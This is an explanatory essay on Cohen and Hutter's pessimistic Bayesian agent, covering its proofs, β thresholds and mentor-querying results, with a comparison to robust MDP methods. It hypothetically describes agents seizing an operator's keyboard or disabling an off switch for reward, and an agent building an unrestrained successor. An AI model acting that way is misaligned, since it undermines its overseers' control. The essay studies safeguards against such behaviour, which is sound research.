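A guarantee about reward doesn't rule out a catastrophe, because the true environment may reward one. For example, an agent that seizes its operators' keyboard might really collect a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If the set contained only the true world-model, the agent would have an incentive to seize the keyboard. The set therefore also needs some false models that predict low reward for such actions.

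For any world-model ν and any event E, such as "the robot has just driven onto the lake", the variant ν_E makes the same predictions as ν until E happens, then predicts a reward of 0 forever. If the set contains ν_E, an action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent will choose another action if one has a positive worst-case value, and otherwise it will ask the mentor.

Evidence can't rule out ν_E before E happens, because until then the weights of ν_E and ν keep their starting ratio. If ν_E starts with a fiftieth of ν's weight and ν's weight is now 0.9, then ν_E's weight is 0.018, and the set must include ν_E for any β of at least 0.982.

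The variant of the true environment, μ_E, also meets the condition about the true environment. It differs only in replacing some later rewards with 0, so until E happens, a policy's value in μ_E is never higher than its true value. During that time, an agent with μ_E in its set can't overestimate its prospects, even if the set no longer contains the true environment.

Without such variants, no value of β helps. If a robot's models differ on how smooth the ice is but all predict that it will hold, the robot will drive onto the lake at any level of pessimism.

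The designer can't write a variant for every dangerous event, because nobody can list them. Cohen and Hutter instead include every world-model that a program can compute within certain limits of time and memory. A program for ν_E only has to run the program for ν and check at each step whether E has happened, so it stays within the limits if checking for E takes little enough time and memory. The designer then needs an upper bound on the computation required to recognise the bad event, but not a definition of it. The example in Cohen's 2020 post on the agent is "Everyone is probably about to be dead." A different set would also work if it contained ν_E whenever it contained ν, for every event E the designer cares about. Variants for more complicated events generally have less prior weight, so these events require a higher β.

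### Enough exclusions to leave an option open

Everything is new under some description. For example, the robot's next trip to the village will be its first on that date. The list contains a model in which driving on that date ends all reward, and a similar model for staying at home. If the set included all such models, every policy would have a worst-case value of 0 and the rule could not choose between policies. Cohen and Hutter's agent asks the mentor when this happens, so it would ask forever if it took the worst case over its full list.

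As with the model in which the road collapses tomorrow, only a low prior weight can keep these models out of the set. Suppose the true model, in which rewards go on as usual, has a prior weight of 1/2, "reward stops at step 1" has 1/4, "reward stops at step 2" has 1/8, and so on. Each positive reward rules out one of the models in which reward stops. Just before step 5, the true model has 94% of the posterior. This isn't enough at β = 0.95, so the agent adds the next heaviest model, "reward stops at step 5", and every policy's worst case is 0. Just before step 6, the true model has 97% and is the only model in the set. The agent therefore asks for help at the first five steps and then acts on its own. It asks for help at the first ten steps with β = 0.999, and at the first twenty with β = 0.999999.

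The example works because the rewards are positive. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true reward is always at least some fixed positive amount, and prove that the agent then finds every option worthless only finitely many times. A cleaning robot that gets 0 for a dirty floor would break this assumption, but the designer could fix this by adding a small constant to every reward and rescaling. Cohen notes that forgetting this step would invalidate the performance results but not the safety results.

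Another way to exclude models is to assume something about the world. In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues choose the sequence of actions with the best worst-case return over every environment compatible with both the data and some prior knowledge. They work out the case where the environment is deterministic and Lipschitz continuous, so a small change in the state can make only a limited difference to what follows. If reward can't change by more than 0.02 per metre, a spot ten metres from one that gave a reward of 0.9 must give at least 0.7, even if the agent has never been there. This assumption rules out many disasters, but it is false of a frozen lake, where thick ice and open water can be less than a metre apart.

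### Agreement about what the agent has lived through

If the models in the set still disagreed about the road after a winter of driving on it, the road's worst-case value would stay too low, and the robot would keep turning to its mentor for a task it had mastered. Cohen and Hutter rule this out with their Merging of Top Opinions lemma.

The lemma concerns the prediction of an infinite sequence of symbols. The true distribution P is on a countable list of candidates, each with a positive prior weight. After the first t − 1 symbols, written x, the distance d(P, Q | x) between P and a candidate Q is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event in the rest of the sequence. For any β strictly between 0 and 1, with probability 1,

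the maximum, over Q in the model set at time t, of d(P, Q | x) → 0 as t → ∞

Every model in the set eventually makes nearly the same predictions about the entire future as the true model, even though which models are in the set may keep changing.

The proof starts from the fact that, with probability 1, either a candidate model's predictions converge to the true probabilities or its weight falls to zero. For example, suppose a lever pays out with probability 0.9 and a model puts the probability at 0.5. After 50 pulls with 45 payouts, the model's weight relative to the truth has shrunk by a factor of about 100 million. A model that keeps making different predictions from the truth keeps losing weight in this way, whatever weight it started with.

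With infinitely many candidates this isn't enough. Each one might lose its weight in turn while another takes its place, so that the set always holds some model that hasn't merged yet. Cohen and Hutter therefore prove that the long-run weights of all the candidates add up to exactly 1, which rules out losing weight to an endless succession of new models. For such a loss to occur, models far down the list, with a tiny total prior weight, would have to hold a fixed share of the posterior infinitely often. That would require them to outpredict the truth by an enormous factor infinitely often, and the chance of outpredicting the truth by a factor of c infinitely often is at most 1/c.

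Some finite group of candidates, each with a positive long-run weight, therefore eventually holds nearly all the posterior. From some point on, the model set contains only members of this group. Each member's predictions converge to the truth, and because the group is finite, there is a time after which all of them are close to it. The argument needs β to be less than 1, because at 1 the set would have to contain every surviving model on the list, possibly infinitely many.

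For the agent, the symbols are the actions, observations and rewards at each step, including steps when the mentor acted. The models therefore come to agree about the consequences of what the agent and mentor actually do, but not necessarily about anything else, so the robot can stay cautious about the ice as long as nobody drives on it. The lemma does not show how long the merging takes.

### Other ways to build the set

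Most research on the worst-case rule uses robust Markov decision processes, in which the agent knows the possible states but not the exact probabilities of moving between them. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, dates active work in the field from the mid-2000s. Cohen and Hutter object that the early papers assume the agent has approximately correct probabilities for every state. To learn them, an agent would have to visit every failure state the method is supposed to help it avoid.

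A common construction is a confidence region. The agent counts how often an action led to each state, takes the observed frequencies, and includes every set of probabilities within a certain distance of them. In a version that Petrik and Russell examine, the distance (the sum of the absolute differences) can be at most

√( (2/n) × log( S × A × 2^S / δ ) )

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted chance of error. This requires no prior, only that the recorded transitions come from the true probabilities. But it is very wide. With three states, one action, ten observations and δ = 0.1, the distance is about 1.05, and no two distributions can be further apart than 2. If five of the ten observations led to a state worth 1 and the rest to states worth 0, the estimated value is 0.5 and the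 worst case is 0. It takes about 270 observations with the same frequencies to raise the worst case to 0.4.

Petrik and Russell show that much of a confidence region's width is unnecessary, because the region protects every possible policy at once when only the chosen one needs protection. They compared methods on a single transition into five states worth 1 to 5, using each to compute a lower bound meant to be right 95% of the time. The bounds from confidence regions and from the smallest Bayesian regions around the posterior mean were never wrong. Petrik and Russell's own method gave bounds that were wrong 5% of the time, as the target allowed. On two complete decision problems, even their method's bounds were never wrong, so it was still more cautious than necessary.

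*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) gives each transition probability its own interval, using an exact formula for repeated trials. After 20 trips without a collapse, a 95% interval for the chance that the road collapses on a trip runs from 0 to about 17%. After 200 trips, it runs from 0 to about 2%. Where there are no data, the set contains every possible distribution. The chance that the ice breaks on an untried lake could then be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case is certain breakage, so the robot will never cross, even if it has driven over a hundred similar lakes. Each of Cohen and Hutter's world-models covers all the lakes, so data from one lake can inform predictions about another.

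The agent can use a likelihood threshold instead of a distance. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) keeps every hypothesis whose relative likelihood is at least α. By Wilks's 1938 theorem, this set is approximately a confidence region, given enough data and certain regularity conditions. With one unknown parameter, an α of about 0.15 corresponds to 95% confidence. The method uses no prior weights, which is an advantage for a small, smooth family of hypotheses but makes it fail on Cohen and Hutter's list. The model in which the road collapses tomorrow has as high a relative likelihood as any other, so no threshold can remove it.

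A designer may also start from a handful of concrete scenarios. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) forms a set by mixing several such models, for example one for each pattern of customer demand. The set grows as the scenarios diverge, which makes the policy more cautious. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) begins with every known type of threat and narrows the set as sensor data come in. Both methods are easy to interpret, but they depend on the designer to think of the relevant dangers. If every scenario wrongly assumes that a sheet of ice will hold, for example, the policy will not guard against the ice breaking.

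All of these methods look for a single correct distribution. A looser approach makes each hypothesis a closed convex set of distributions. One hypothesis might be that the ice holds with a probability between 0.7 and 1. It would be correct as long as the true probability stayed within that range, even if it changed from day to day. This approach is attractive because the agent doesn't need an exact model of its surroundings. It could hardly have one, since, as *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) points out, the physical world is far more computationally complex than any agent in it.

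### How much pessimism is too much

Chris Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme pessimism did a learner on a simulated cliff more harm than good, included an attempted compromise. As García and Fernández describe it, the algorithm values the next state at (1 − β) times the value of its best action plus β times the value of its worst. (This β is unrelated to posterior weights.) When β is 0, the rule is ordinary Q-learning, a standard algorithm that assumes the best action will follow, and when β is 1, it is fully pessimistic. At 0.5, the learner was already as pessimistic as under Heger's worst-outcome rule, although it sometimes reached its goal.

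A likely reason is that this sort of pessimism compounds with each step. A learner that assumes an even chance of taking the worst action at each of ten steps along a cliff edge puts its chance of getting through at about one in a thousand. Gaskett's algorithms took no minimum over world-models, so the results don't measure how Cohen and Hutter's agent would do. But they suggest that an intermediate level of pessimism may not produce moderate behaviour.

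Cohen acknowledged that a higher β, which makes the agent more pessimistic, also means it needs more observations before it starts to act. He thought it almost certain, though he hadn't tried to prove it, that a more pessimistic agent is also less likely to do better than a human. At a β high enough to be safe, he wrote, the agent "might never learn to be particularly superhuman". Rohin Shah put it more bluntly, saying that the agent may end up always deferring to the mentor and so be useless.

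Cohen and Hutter prove that, under their assumptions, the probability of asking the mentor tends to 0 for any fixed β below 1, so "always" is too strong if taken literally. But they have no bound on how long this takes, so the agent could still need its mentor for longer than is practical.

Shah more broadly doubted whether a method that leaves human values unspecified can be both safe and useful, and compared the approach to impact measures, which penalise an agent for large effects on the world, whether good or bad. The variants ν_E show why this doubt is reasonable. The first cure for a disease is as unprecedented as the first engineered plague, and an agent that doesn't know what people want has to treat both with suspicion. A mentor can take the first step towards the cure, but then the agent is useful only where somebody else is willing to act first.

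Cohen and Hutter reply by asking how often people fail to notice and exploit a pattern that, given what they have seen, is 99% likely to be real. Their hesitant answer is "very often", and an agent with a β of 0.99 could be expected to exploit those patterns. This is a fair argument that such an agent would be useful, but it is less reassuring at the higher values of β that safety may require. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its description, a variant of the true model that adds an event taking 20 extra bits to describe has about a millionth of the true model's weight. To be sure of including that variant, the designer needs a β of at least about 0.999999. People surely overlook patterns that are almost certain less often than those that are 99% likely, but nobody has measured how much less often.

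Choosing any such figure also assumes that the posterior weights are trustworthy. If an overconfident agent gives a weight of one in a billion to the world-model that predicts a real danger, it will probably leave that model out of the set even at a β of 0.999999. Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), concludes that his pessimistic agents need more efficient algorithms for measuring uncertainty well, and develops one for a particular class of statistical models.

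## The proof that the agent avoids unprecedented events

If the true environment is on the agent's list, Cohen and Hutter can bound the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause any single event that a program can recognise with little enough computation. They call this result the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. In a comment on Cohen's 2020 post, Rohin Shah gives the example of a big red button, which the agent will very probably never press unless the mentor has pressed it before.

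### The statement

An event E is a set of histories that each end in an action. E happens at step t if the history of all earlier steps, followed by the action taken at t, is in the set. E has happened by step t if it happened at t or at any earlier step. For example, "the robot drives onto the lake" is an event because the history and the action determine whether it happens. They don't determine whether the ice then breaks, which the robot learns only from its next observation.

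Write μ for the true environment and w(μ) for its prior weight. For every eligible event E there is a constant c_E, greater than 0, such that with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

the following holds at every step of the agent's unending life: if E has not happened before, then it does not happen now, unless the mentor chose the action.

As β approaches 1, this probability approaches 1, so for any given event and acceptable chance of failure, a designer can find a high enough β. But no β below 1 is high enough for every event, because c_E can be arbitrarily small for complicated events. The formula can also give a bound that guarantees nothing. With β = 0.99, c_E = 0.001 and w(μ) = 0.5, the lower bound on the probability is −19. Cohen and Hutter used a β of 0.99 when they argued that the agent would be useful, so that argument and the safety theorem apply to quite different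 agents.

Eligibility depends on computing time and memory. Suppose the list contains every world-model that needs at most about t² computing steps to produce its first t observations and rewards. The variant of the true environment in which E ends all reward must also check for E at each of those t steps. If each check takes at most about t computing steps, the checks add about t², for a total of about 2t². Cohen and Hutter therefore require that the sum of two permitted running times is also permitted, and that a program can check for E in 1/t of the time allowed to a world-model. With the t² limit and t = 1,000, the model gets about a million computing steps and each check gets about a thousand. If the limit is "any polynomial in t", it is still polynomial after dividing by t, so every event that a program can check in polynomial time is eligible.

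The limits make the result somewhat less general. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) analyse a successor to this agent without such limits in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their guarantee covers every event that a program can decide, but no computer can run the agent. They note that with limits on time and memory, an algorithm exists but is still very slow.

### The proof, step by step

The proof follows one disaster variant, μ_E, which copies the true environment μ until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The time limits guarantee that μ_E is on the list, so it has positive prior weight. The constant c_E is the ratio of prior weights, w(μ_E) / w(μ).

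Until E happens, the ratio of their weights stays where it started:

w(μ_E | h) = c_E × w(μ | h)

As long as the true environment keeps a reasonable weight, so does μ_E. But an unlucky run of data can favour a false model and reduce the true environment's weight, so the proof needs a limit on how far that weight will ever fall.

The lever from the start pays out with probability 0.9 under one model and 0.5 under the other. If the first model is true and has a weight of 0.7, the useful quantity is the reciprocal of that weight, 1/0.7, or about 1.43. With probability 0.9 the lever pays out, the true model's weight rises to 0.81 and the reciprocal falls to 1.24. With probability 0.1 it doesn't pay out, the weight falls to 0.32 and the reciprocal rises to 3.14. The probability-weighted average of the two reciprocals is 0.9 × 1.24 + 0.1 × 3.14, or about 1.43, the same as before the pull.

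This is no accident of the numbers. By Bayes' rule, an outcome x multiplies the reciprocal by ξ(x)/μ(x), where μ(x) is the true probability of x and ξ(x) is the probability that the agent's whole weighted mixture of models gives to it. The average of this factor over the true probabilities is

Σ μ(x) × ξ(x)/μ(x) = Σ ξ(x) = 1

If the rival models allow outcomes that are impossible under the true model, the average is below 1, which only helps the proof. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

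By Doob's martingale inequality, if such a quantity is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. Cohen and Hutter explain this with a bet. If the probability were higher, a gambler could buy a share of the martingale at the start, sell it if its price reached c times the starting price, and make money on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

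When the reciprocal rises a hundredfold, the weight falls to a hundredth, so the probability that the true environment's weight *ever* falls to a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1%. This bound holds under every policy, so the agent's actions can't push the probability above 1%. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the same inequality to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

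If the true environment's weight stays above (1 − β)/c_E, then μ_E's weight stays above 1 − β, so μ_E is always in the model set. Any plan whose next action causes E therefore has a worst-case value of 0. The agent doesn't cause E itself, because it picks a plan with a positive worst-case value or, if there is none, asks the mentor.

The agent can therefore fail only if the true environment's weight falls from w(μ) to (1 − β)/c_E or lower. This means the weight shrinks by a factor of at least c_E × w(μ)/(1 − β), which by Doob's inequality happens with probability at most (1 − β)/(c_E × w(μ)), as the theorem requires.

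### How close to 1 must β be?

For a failure chance of at most δ, the bound requires

1 − β ≤ δ × c_E × w(μ)

With δ at 1%, some illustrative values are:

| Weight of the true environment, w(μ) | c_E | Largest permitted 1 − β |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.5 | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 2⁻²⁰ (about 10⁻⁶) | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.5 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁻³⁰) | 4 × 10⁻³³ |

In the first row, the model set must cover all but one part in a hundred billion of the posterior. Cohen and Hutter think w(μ) is less of a problem than it appears, because the mentor could take the first N actions and the posterior at that point could serve as the agent's prior. They expect this to make w(μ) quite large. If w(μ) rises from one in a million to 0.5, the permitted 1 − β is half a million times larger, as in the second row.

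But a designer who counted on 0.5 would be optimistic. The robot learns nothing about the ice from a winter on the road, so its three ice models keep their ratio of 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.1. If the third is true, its weight stays at 0.1 until somebody tests the ice or other evidence arrives, and the permitted value of 1 − β is 10⁻⁶.

The other constant, c_E, is a bigger worry. If each extra bit of program halves a model's prior weight, c_E is at least 2^(-k), where k is the number of extra bits in the program for μ_E. Nearly all of that extra code is for recognising E. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) counts the bits in the same way for models of how a person acts.

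On this scale, a c_E of 10⁻³ corresponds to about ten bits, slightly more than one typed character. Recognising that everyone is probably about to die surely takes more bits, though perhaps not far more if the program for μ already tracks who is alive. At a hundred bits, the permitted 1 − β is about 4 × 10⁻³³. Nobody has estimated c_E for a real catastrophe, so nobody knows what β the theorem would require.

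The guarantee is somewhat stronger than the table suggests, because a single failure probability covers many events at once. The guarantee fails only if the true environment loses too much weight, and a weight that is high enough for one event with a c_E of 10⁻³ is high enough for every eligible event with a c_E at least that large. With β set as in the second row, the agent has a 99% chance of never being the first to cause any of these events.

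The bound is also sufficient but not necessary. The proof uses only the variant of the true environment, but the variant of a false model deters the agent just as well. Suppose the heaviest model is false and has a weight of 0.3, and its variant for E has a thousandth of that, 0.0003. An agent with β = 0.9998 includes this variant and won't cause E at that step, even if the true environment's weight is one in a billion. The proof can't rely on this, because a false model may lose its weight at any time.

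Ebtekar and Cohen avoid the problem by counting all the variants together. Their agent averages over world-models like an ordinary Bayesian agent, but its prior allows rewards as low as −L, for some large L, while real rewards stay between 0 and 1. Every model that still fits the data has a variant in which E is followed by a reward of −L forever. Together these variants hold at least a fixed share p of the posterior, however it is divided among the models. An action that causes E then has an average value of at most 1 − (L + 1)p. If p is one in a million, an L of two million makes this less than −1. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's best option has an average value of −1 or lower. Otherwise the agent takes its best option, so it doesn't cause E.

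This guarantee holds with certainty once L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the environment or on E. This threshold doesn't depend on the weight of the true environment, which is why Ebtekar and Cohen describe the 2020 bound as looser. It still depends on K(E), and each extra bit doubles the required L, much as it halves the permitted 1 − β in the older theorem.

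### Forbidden actions and useless changes

Cohen and Hutter call one of their two corollaries "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent never takes an action to which the mentor's policy gives probability 0 approaches 1. To prove this, let E be the event that someone takes such an action. The mentor never causes E, by definition, and the agent is probably never the first to cause it, so E probably never happens.

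This corollary is weaker for a human mentor than its name suggests. It requires a program that can tell, within the time and memory limits, when the mentor's probability is exactly 0. For a person, such a program could be very long, which would make c_E tiny. Human error also limits the corollary. If a tired operator would press the wrong key once in a billion times, the probability is not 0, and the corollary doesn't rule out the agent pressing that key every day. The corollary is better suited to mentors that are simple programs, and Ebtekar and Cohen's matching result for their own agent assumes that its mentors are short programs.

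The other corollary is about instrumentally useful events, meaning events that help the agent achieve its goal, which here is reward. Cohen and Hutter call an event possibly instrumentally useful if, in some future history, a policy is about to cause the event and still has a positive value. When μ_E is in the model set, no policy about to cause E has a positive worst-case value. So, with the same probability as in the theorem, no eligible unprecedented event is possibly instrumentally useful to the agent.

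They call this result "fairly trivial", and it follows directly from the proof. It matters because many worries about capable agents concern things they might do to get reward, such as disabling an off switch. An agent that maximises average value has a reason to disable the switch whenever it expects more reward from doing so. The pessimistic agent assigns zero value to disabling the switch as long as nobody has done it before.

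The agent may still start a plan that ends in E. With a discount factor of 0.9, a plan that earns a reward of 1 at each of ten steps and then causes E has a value of 0.65 under μ_E, because the rewards come before E. This is higher than the value of 0.6 for the robot's road. The agent recalculates at every step and will probably refuse to take the last one, but by then it may have no good alternatives.

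### How far the guarantee reaches

Ebtekar and Cohen admit that their agent, like the older one, doesn't distinguish good new events from bad ones. The agent won't achieve a result that requires more skill than any mentor has if a short program can recognise that result. They suggest using more powerful or more adventurous mentors, provided that formal verification can show those mentors are safe.

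Simple new events will also keep occurring for a long time. Cohen and colleagues considered the simplest event that has not yet occurred but will, and proved that its complexity grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem no longer protects against E once E has happened. If the mentor drives across the lake in January and collects a positive reward, the data contradict μ_E and its weight drops to 0 permanently. The theorem then gives no assurance that the robot will stay off the ice in March, at least not through this event. "The robot drives onto the lake for the second time" is a different event, which a program can recognise with a counter, but its description is longer, so it needs a higher β.

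Ebtekar and Cohen show that their agent can cause the nth occurrence of E only if n × (log₂(n + 1))² is greater than L / 2^(K(E) + C). If L is a thousand times the minimum needed to stop the agent from causing the first occurrence, only a mentor can cause the first 36. The protection fades gradually as E recurs, which is sensible if E is harmless, but less so if E did no harm only because the mentors were lucky.

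Delayed harm is harder to cover. Suppose the designer chooses "the robot's camera shows broken ice" as E. E has not happened when the robot drives onto the lake. If the ice then breaks and the camera shows it, *every* possible next action completes a history in E. All plans are now worth 0 under μ_E, so the agent asks the mentor, whose choice formally causes E. The theorem therefore holds even though the robot is already in the lake.

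The variant μ_E makes driving onto the ice less attractive, but only in proportion to the risk. Suppose the ice really has a 10% chance of breaking, and the robot gets a reward of 0.9 at the first step whether or not the ice breaks, then 0.9 at every later step if it holds. With a discount factor of 0.9, crossing is worth 0.82 under μ_E, more than the road's 0.6.

Cohen's 2020 post answers this by noting that "The agent takes an action that will eventually cause E with probability at least p" is also an event, and it happens at the moment of the action. But Cohen concedes that this event may be much harder to compute than E. The obvious way to compute it is to simulate every possible future, and with ten possible observations per step and a delay of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ of them. The description needn't be long, because the program for μ_E already contains μ and can call it. The running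 time is the obstacle, and a designer who raises the limits to admit such events must build an agent that also considers slower world-models.

Often a simpler event is enough. A robot that has never driven onto the lake is probably safe if the model set contains the variant in which driving there ends all reward, whatever the set implies about cameras and broken ice. The danger arises when the fatal action looks ordinary under every short description and only its distant consequences are new.

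The mentor may also cause E, but Cohen and Hutter assume that people can trust the mentor not to. They require less of the mentor than some other schemes require of a supervisor, who has to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions in time to prevent a disaster. The mentor only has to avoid carrying out such a sequence by accident, which may be easy if the sequence is complicated.

But one of Cohen and Hutter's own examples shows that this trust can be misplaced. A mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5. They prove that at any β the agent's long-run share of heads exceeds one half. Suppose an observer is comparing a fair coin with one slightly biased towards heads, and let E be the event that the observer becomes 99% sure the coin isn't fair. E would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen eventually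 when the agent makes most of them.

E is easy to compute, so the theorem also applies to it at a high enough β, and the agent probably doesn't push the observer over 99%. Together the two results imply that the mentor probably does, by flipping the coin with no harmful intent after the agent has brought the count close enough for one flip to be sufficient. Every choice along the way had a precedent. People who rely on the theorem therefore have to trust the mentor in situations that the agent has created, including ones the mentor would never have got into alone. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same concern about their own agent, whose mentors inherit the past actions of other policies, and say that researchers still need to study how feasible it is for mentors never to cause a bad event.

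They also describe a danger they don't yet know how to prevent. The agent might build a successor that lacks its restraints, and a mentor who then took over from the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. If nobody had ever launched a program in the agent's history, launching one would be a new event with a short description, and the guarantee would probably cover it. But in an office where the mentor launches programs every day, one more launch may be new only under a very long description, so the guarantee might not cover it.

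## Asking a mentor, and how well the agent performs

Without a mentor, a pessimistic robot that avoids the frozen lake never learns whether the ice would hold it. If the ice is thick and smooth, the robot gets a reward of 0.6 forever when it could be getting 0.9.

A Bayesian agent can get stuck too, though less quickly. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second has a prior probability of one half of never giving any reward, and otherwise gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875, because there is a 25% chance that the action already gives a reward. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets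 nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward is then 1 in 103, and another try has a value of at most about 0.455. The agent therefore sticks with the first action, and if the second starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent never finds out.

### Exploring without a guide

A designer could instead insist that the agent keep exploring until it can't miss anything. Theorists call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its value approaches, with probability 1, the best that any policy could achieve from that point on. This requirement is modest because earlier mistakes don't count against the agent. An agent in an inescapable pit counts as optimal, since no other policy would do better there.

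Cohen and colleagues proved that even this modest demand ruins the agent. For any event, with probability 1, either the event eventually happens or it becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action would have at least a fixed chance of causing it. Take the event to be the agent's own destruction. The agent then ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, and for an advanced agent in the real world they call the second outcome incapacitation. (They grant that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the option.)

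The proof reverses the disaster variants of the last two sections. Suppose the agent drives onto the lake at full speed exactly n times and then stops. Some computable environment matches everything that has happened so far, except that the next such drive would bring the maximum reward forever. An agent that is sure to become optimal in every computable environment must become optimal in that one, so it can't stop. By the same argument, it must try every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring. If one of these courses of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%.

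The theorem assumes that no sequence of actions in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. An agent that had really reached such a heaven could stop exploring. The assumption is mild, and the theorem's conclusion holds without it for the known asymptotically optimal agents because they explore so thoroughly.

The theorem doesn't apply if a designer no longer requires the agent to be optimal in every computable environment. Much of reinforcement learning drops this requirement by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, which is reasonable in a video game but false in surgery. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

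Their agent, Mentee, maximises average value like any Bayesian agent but leaves all its exploring to a mentor. It asks the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that it eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of asking tends to 0. An agent therefore doesn't need the worst-case rule to catch up with a mentor, but the rule matters for what the agent does when acting alone.

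### When the agent asks

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also explores only through its mentor, but it decides when to ask by comparing values, as the robot under the landslide did. Let X be the value of following a randomly drawn mentor-model (a policy that the mentor might be following) in a randomly drawn world-model, Y the agent's own best worst-case value, and Z the random positive margin. The agent asks the mentor when X is greater than Y + Z. It also asks whenever Y is 0. This "zero condition" occurs only finitely many times if rewards have a positive lower bound.

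Suppose the agent draws models that give X = 0.8, its own worst-case value is Y = 0.5, and Z is uniform between 0 and 2. The agent asks the mentor when Z is below X − Y = 0.3, which has a probability of 0.3/2, or 15%. It never asks when X is 0.5 or less. If half of the draws give X = 0.8 and the other half give X = 0.4, the overall chance of asking is 7.5%.

The random number Z must have some chance of being arbitrarily small, so that the agent may ask even when the mentor looks only slightly better. It must also have some chance of exceeding 1. Since X is never more than 1, the agent acts for itself on those steps (unless Y is 0) and learns what its own policy really earns.

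The agent judges its own plans by the worst case, but judges the mentor's using a world-model drawn at random. If the mentor does very well in a world-model with a weight of 10%, the agent will draw that model a tenth of the time and will sometimes ask the mentor because of it. This way of exploring is called Thompson sampling, after a 1933 paper by William Thompson.

The agent updates its posterior over mentor-models only when the mentor has acted, and it keeps this posterior separate from the one over world-models. If the mentor drives onto the lake, the agent learns about the ice only from what happens next, not from the mentor's choice. This seems wasteful, since a sensible person's willingness to drive on the ice is good evidence that it will hold.

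Each request also gives the mentor control of only one action, although X is the value of following the mentor indefinitely. Suppose a better route yields more reward only after the mentor has chosen ten actions in a row. If the chance of asking stayed at 15% throughout, the mentor would choose all ten about once in 170 million attempts. This is no obstacle with an infinite future, but it suggests that the agent may not learn quickly.

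### Catching up with the mentor

The performance results assume that the true environment is on the agent's list of world-models and that the mentor's true policy is on its list of mentor-models. They hold for any β strictly between 0 and 1. Take any world-model ν and mentor-model π whose posterior weights both stay above some positive level forever. Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1,

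lim inf [ V(π^β, μ, h) − V(π, ν, h) ] ≥ 0

where π^β is the worst-case policy, μ is the true environment and h is the growing history. The "lim inf" means that any shortfall of the first value below the second eventually shrinks to nothing. In the long run, then, the pessimistic policy really earns at least as much as any surviving pair of models predicts for the mentor. They named the theorem Exploiting Surpasses Exploring.

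Two corollaries follow. The true environment and the mentor's true policy are such a pair, so the value of the pessimistic policy eventually at least matches the mentor's. The probability of asking the mentor also tends to 0.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some surviving pair keeps predicting that the mentor would earn noticeably more than the pessimistic policy actually earns.

The agent acts alone often enough that, by the merging lemma, the models in its set converge on what its own policy earns, so Y comes close to the policy's true value. Whenever the agent then draws the surviving pair, X exceeds Y by a clear margin. The probability of drawing that pair together with a small enough Z never falls below some positive number, so the agent keeps asking the mentor.

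Each time the agent asks, the mentor acts. A mentor-model that survives all these observations must predict the mentor's actions correctly in such situations, so the agent sees what the first step of the mentor-model's policy leads to. Every model in the set then comes to agree about that first step. If the predicted advantage came from that step, the worst-case policy would already have taken it, because the agent ranks that policy best. The advantage must therefore come later. There is then some chance that, one step later, the surviving pair still predicts more reward than the agent earns, in which case the agent asks again and learns about the second step too. Repeating the argument shows that the advantage must come later than any finite number of steps.

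Discounting prevents an advantage of 0.03 from coming entirely from rewards after the first 34 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, all those later rewards together contribute at most 0.9³⁴, or about 0.028, to the value.

The result about asking follows because a finite number of surviving pairs eventually hold nearly all the posterior weight, and for each of them X eventually exceeds Y by at most a tiny margin. Since Z is always positive, the probability that Z is smaller than this margin tends to 0.

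The agent could keep asking forever even though its probability of asking tends to 0. For example, an agent that asked with probability 1/t at step t would make about 7 requests in its first thousand steps, about 14 in its first million, and infinitely many in all.

Like asymptotic optimality, the comparison with the mentor starts from whatever situation the agent is already in. A robot at the bottom of the lake meets this standard if it does as well as its mentor would there. The performance theorem therefore doesn't protect the robot from ending up in the lake. That protection has to come from the safety theorem, which may require a β extremely close to 1.

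### Doing better than a coin

The corollary gives a lower bound on the agent's value, and it also explains why the agent outperforms the coin-flipping mentor in Cohen and Hutter's example. The reward is 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails, so the mentor's value is 0.75, and the agent's value must rise to at least that.

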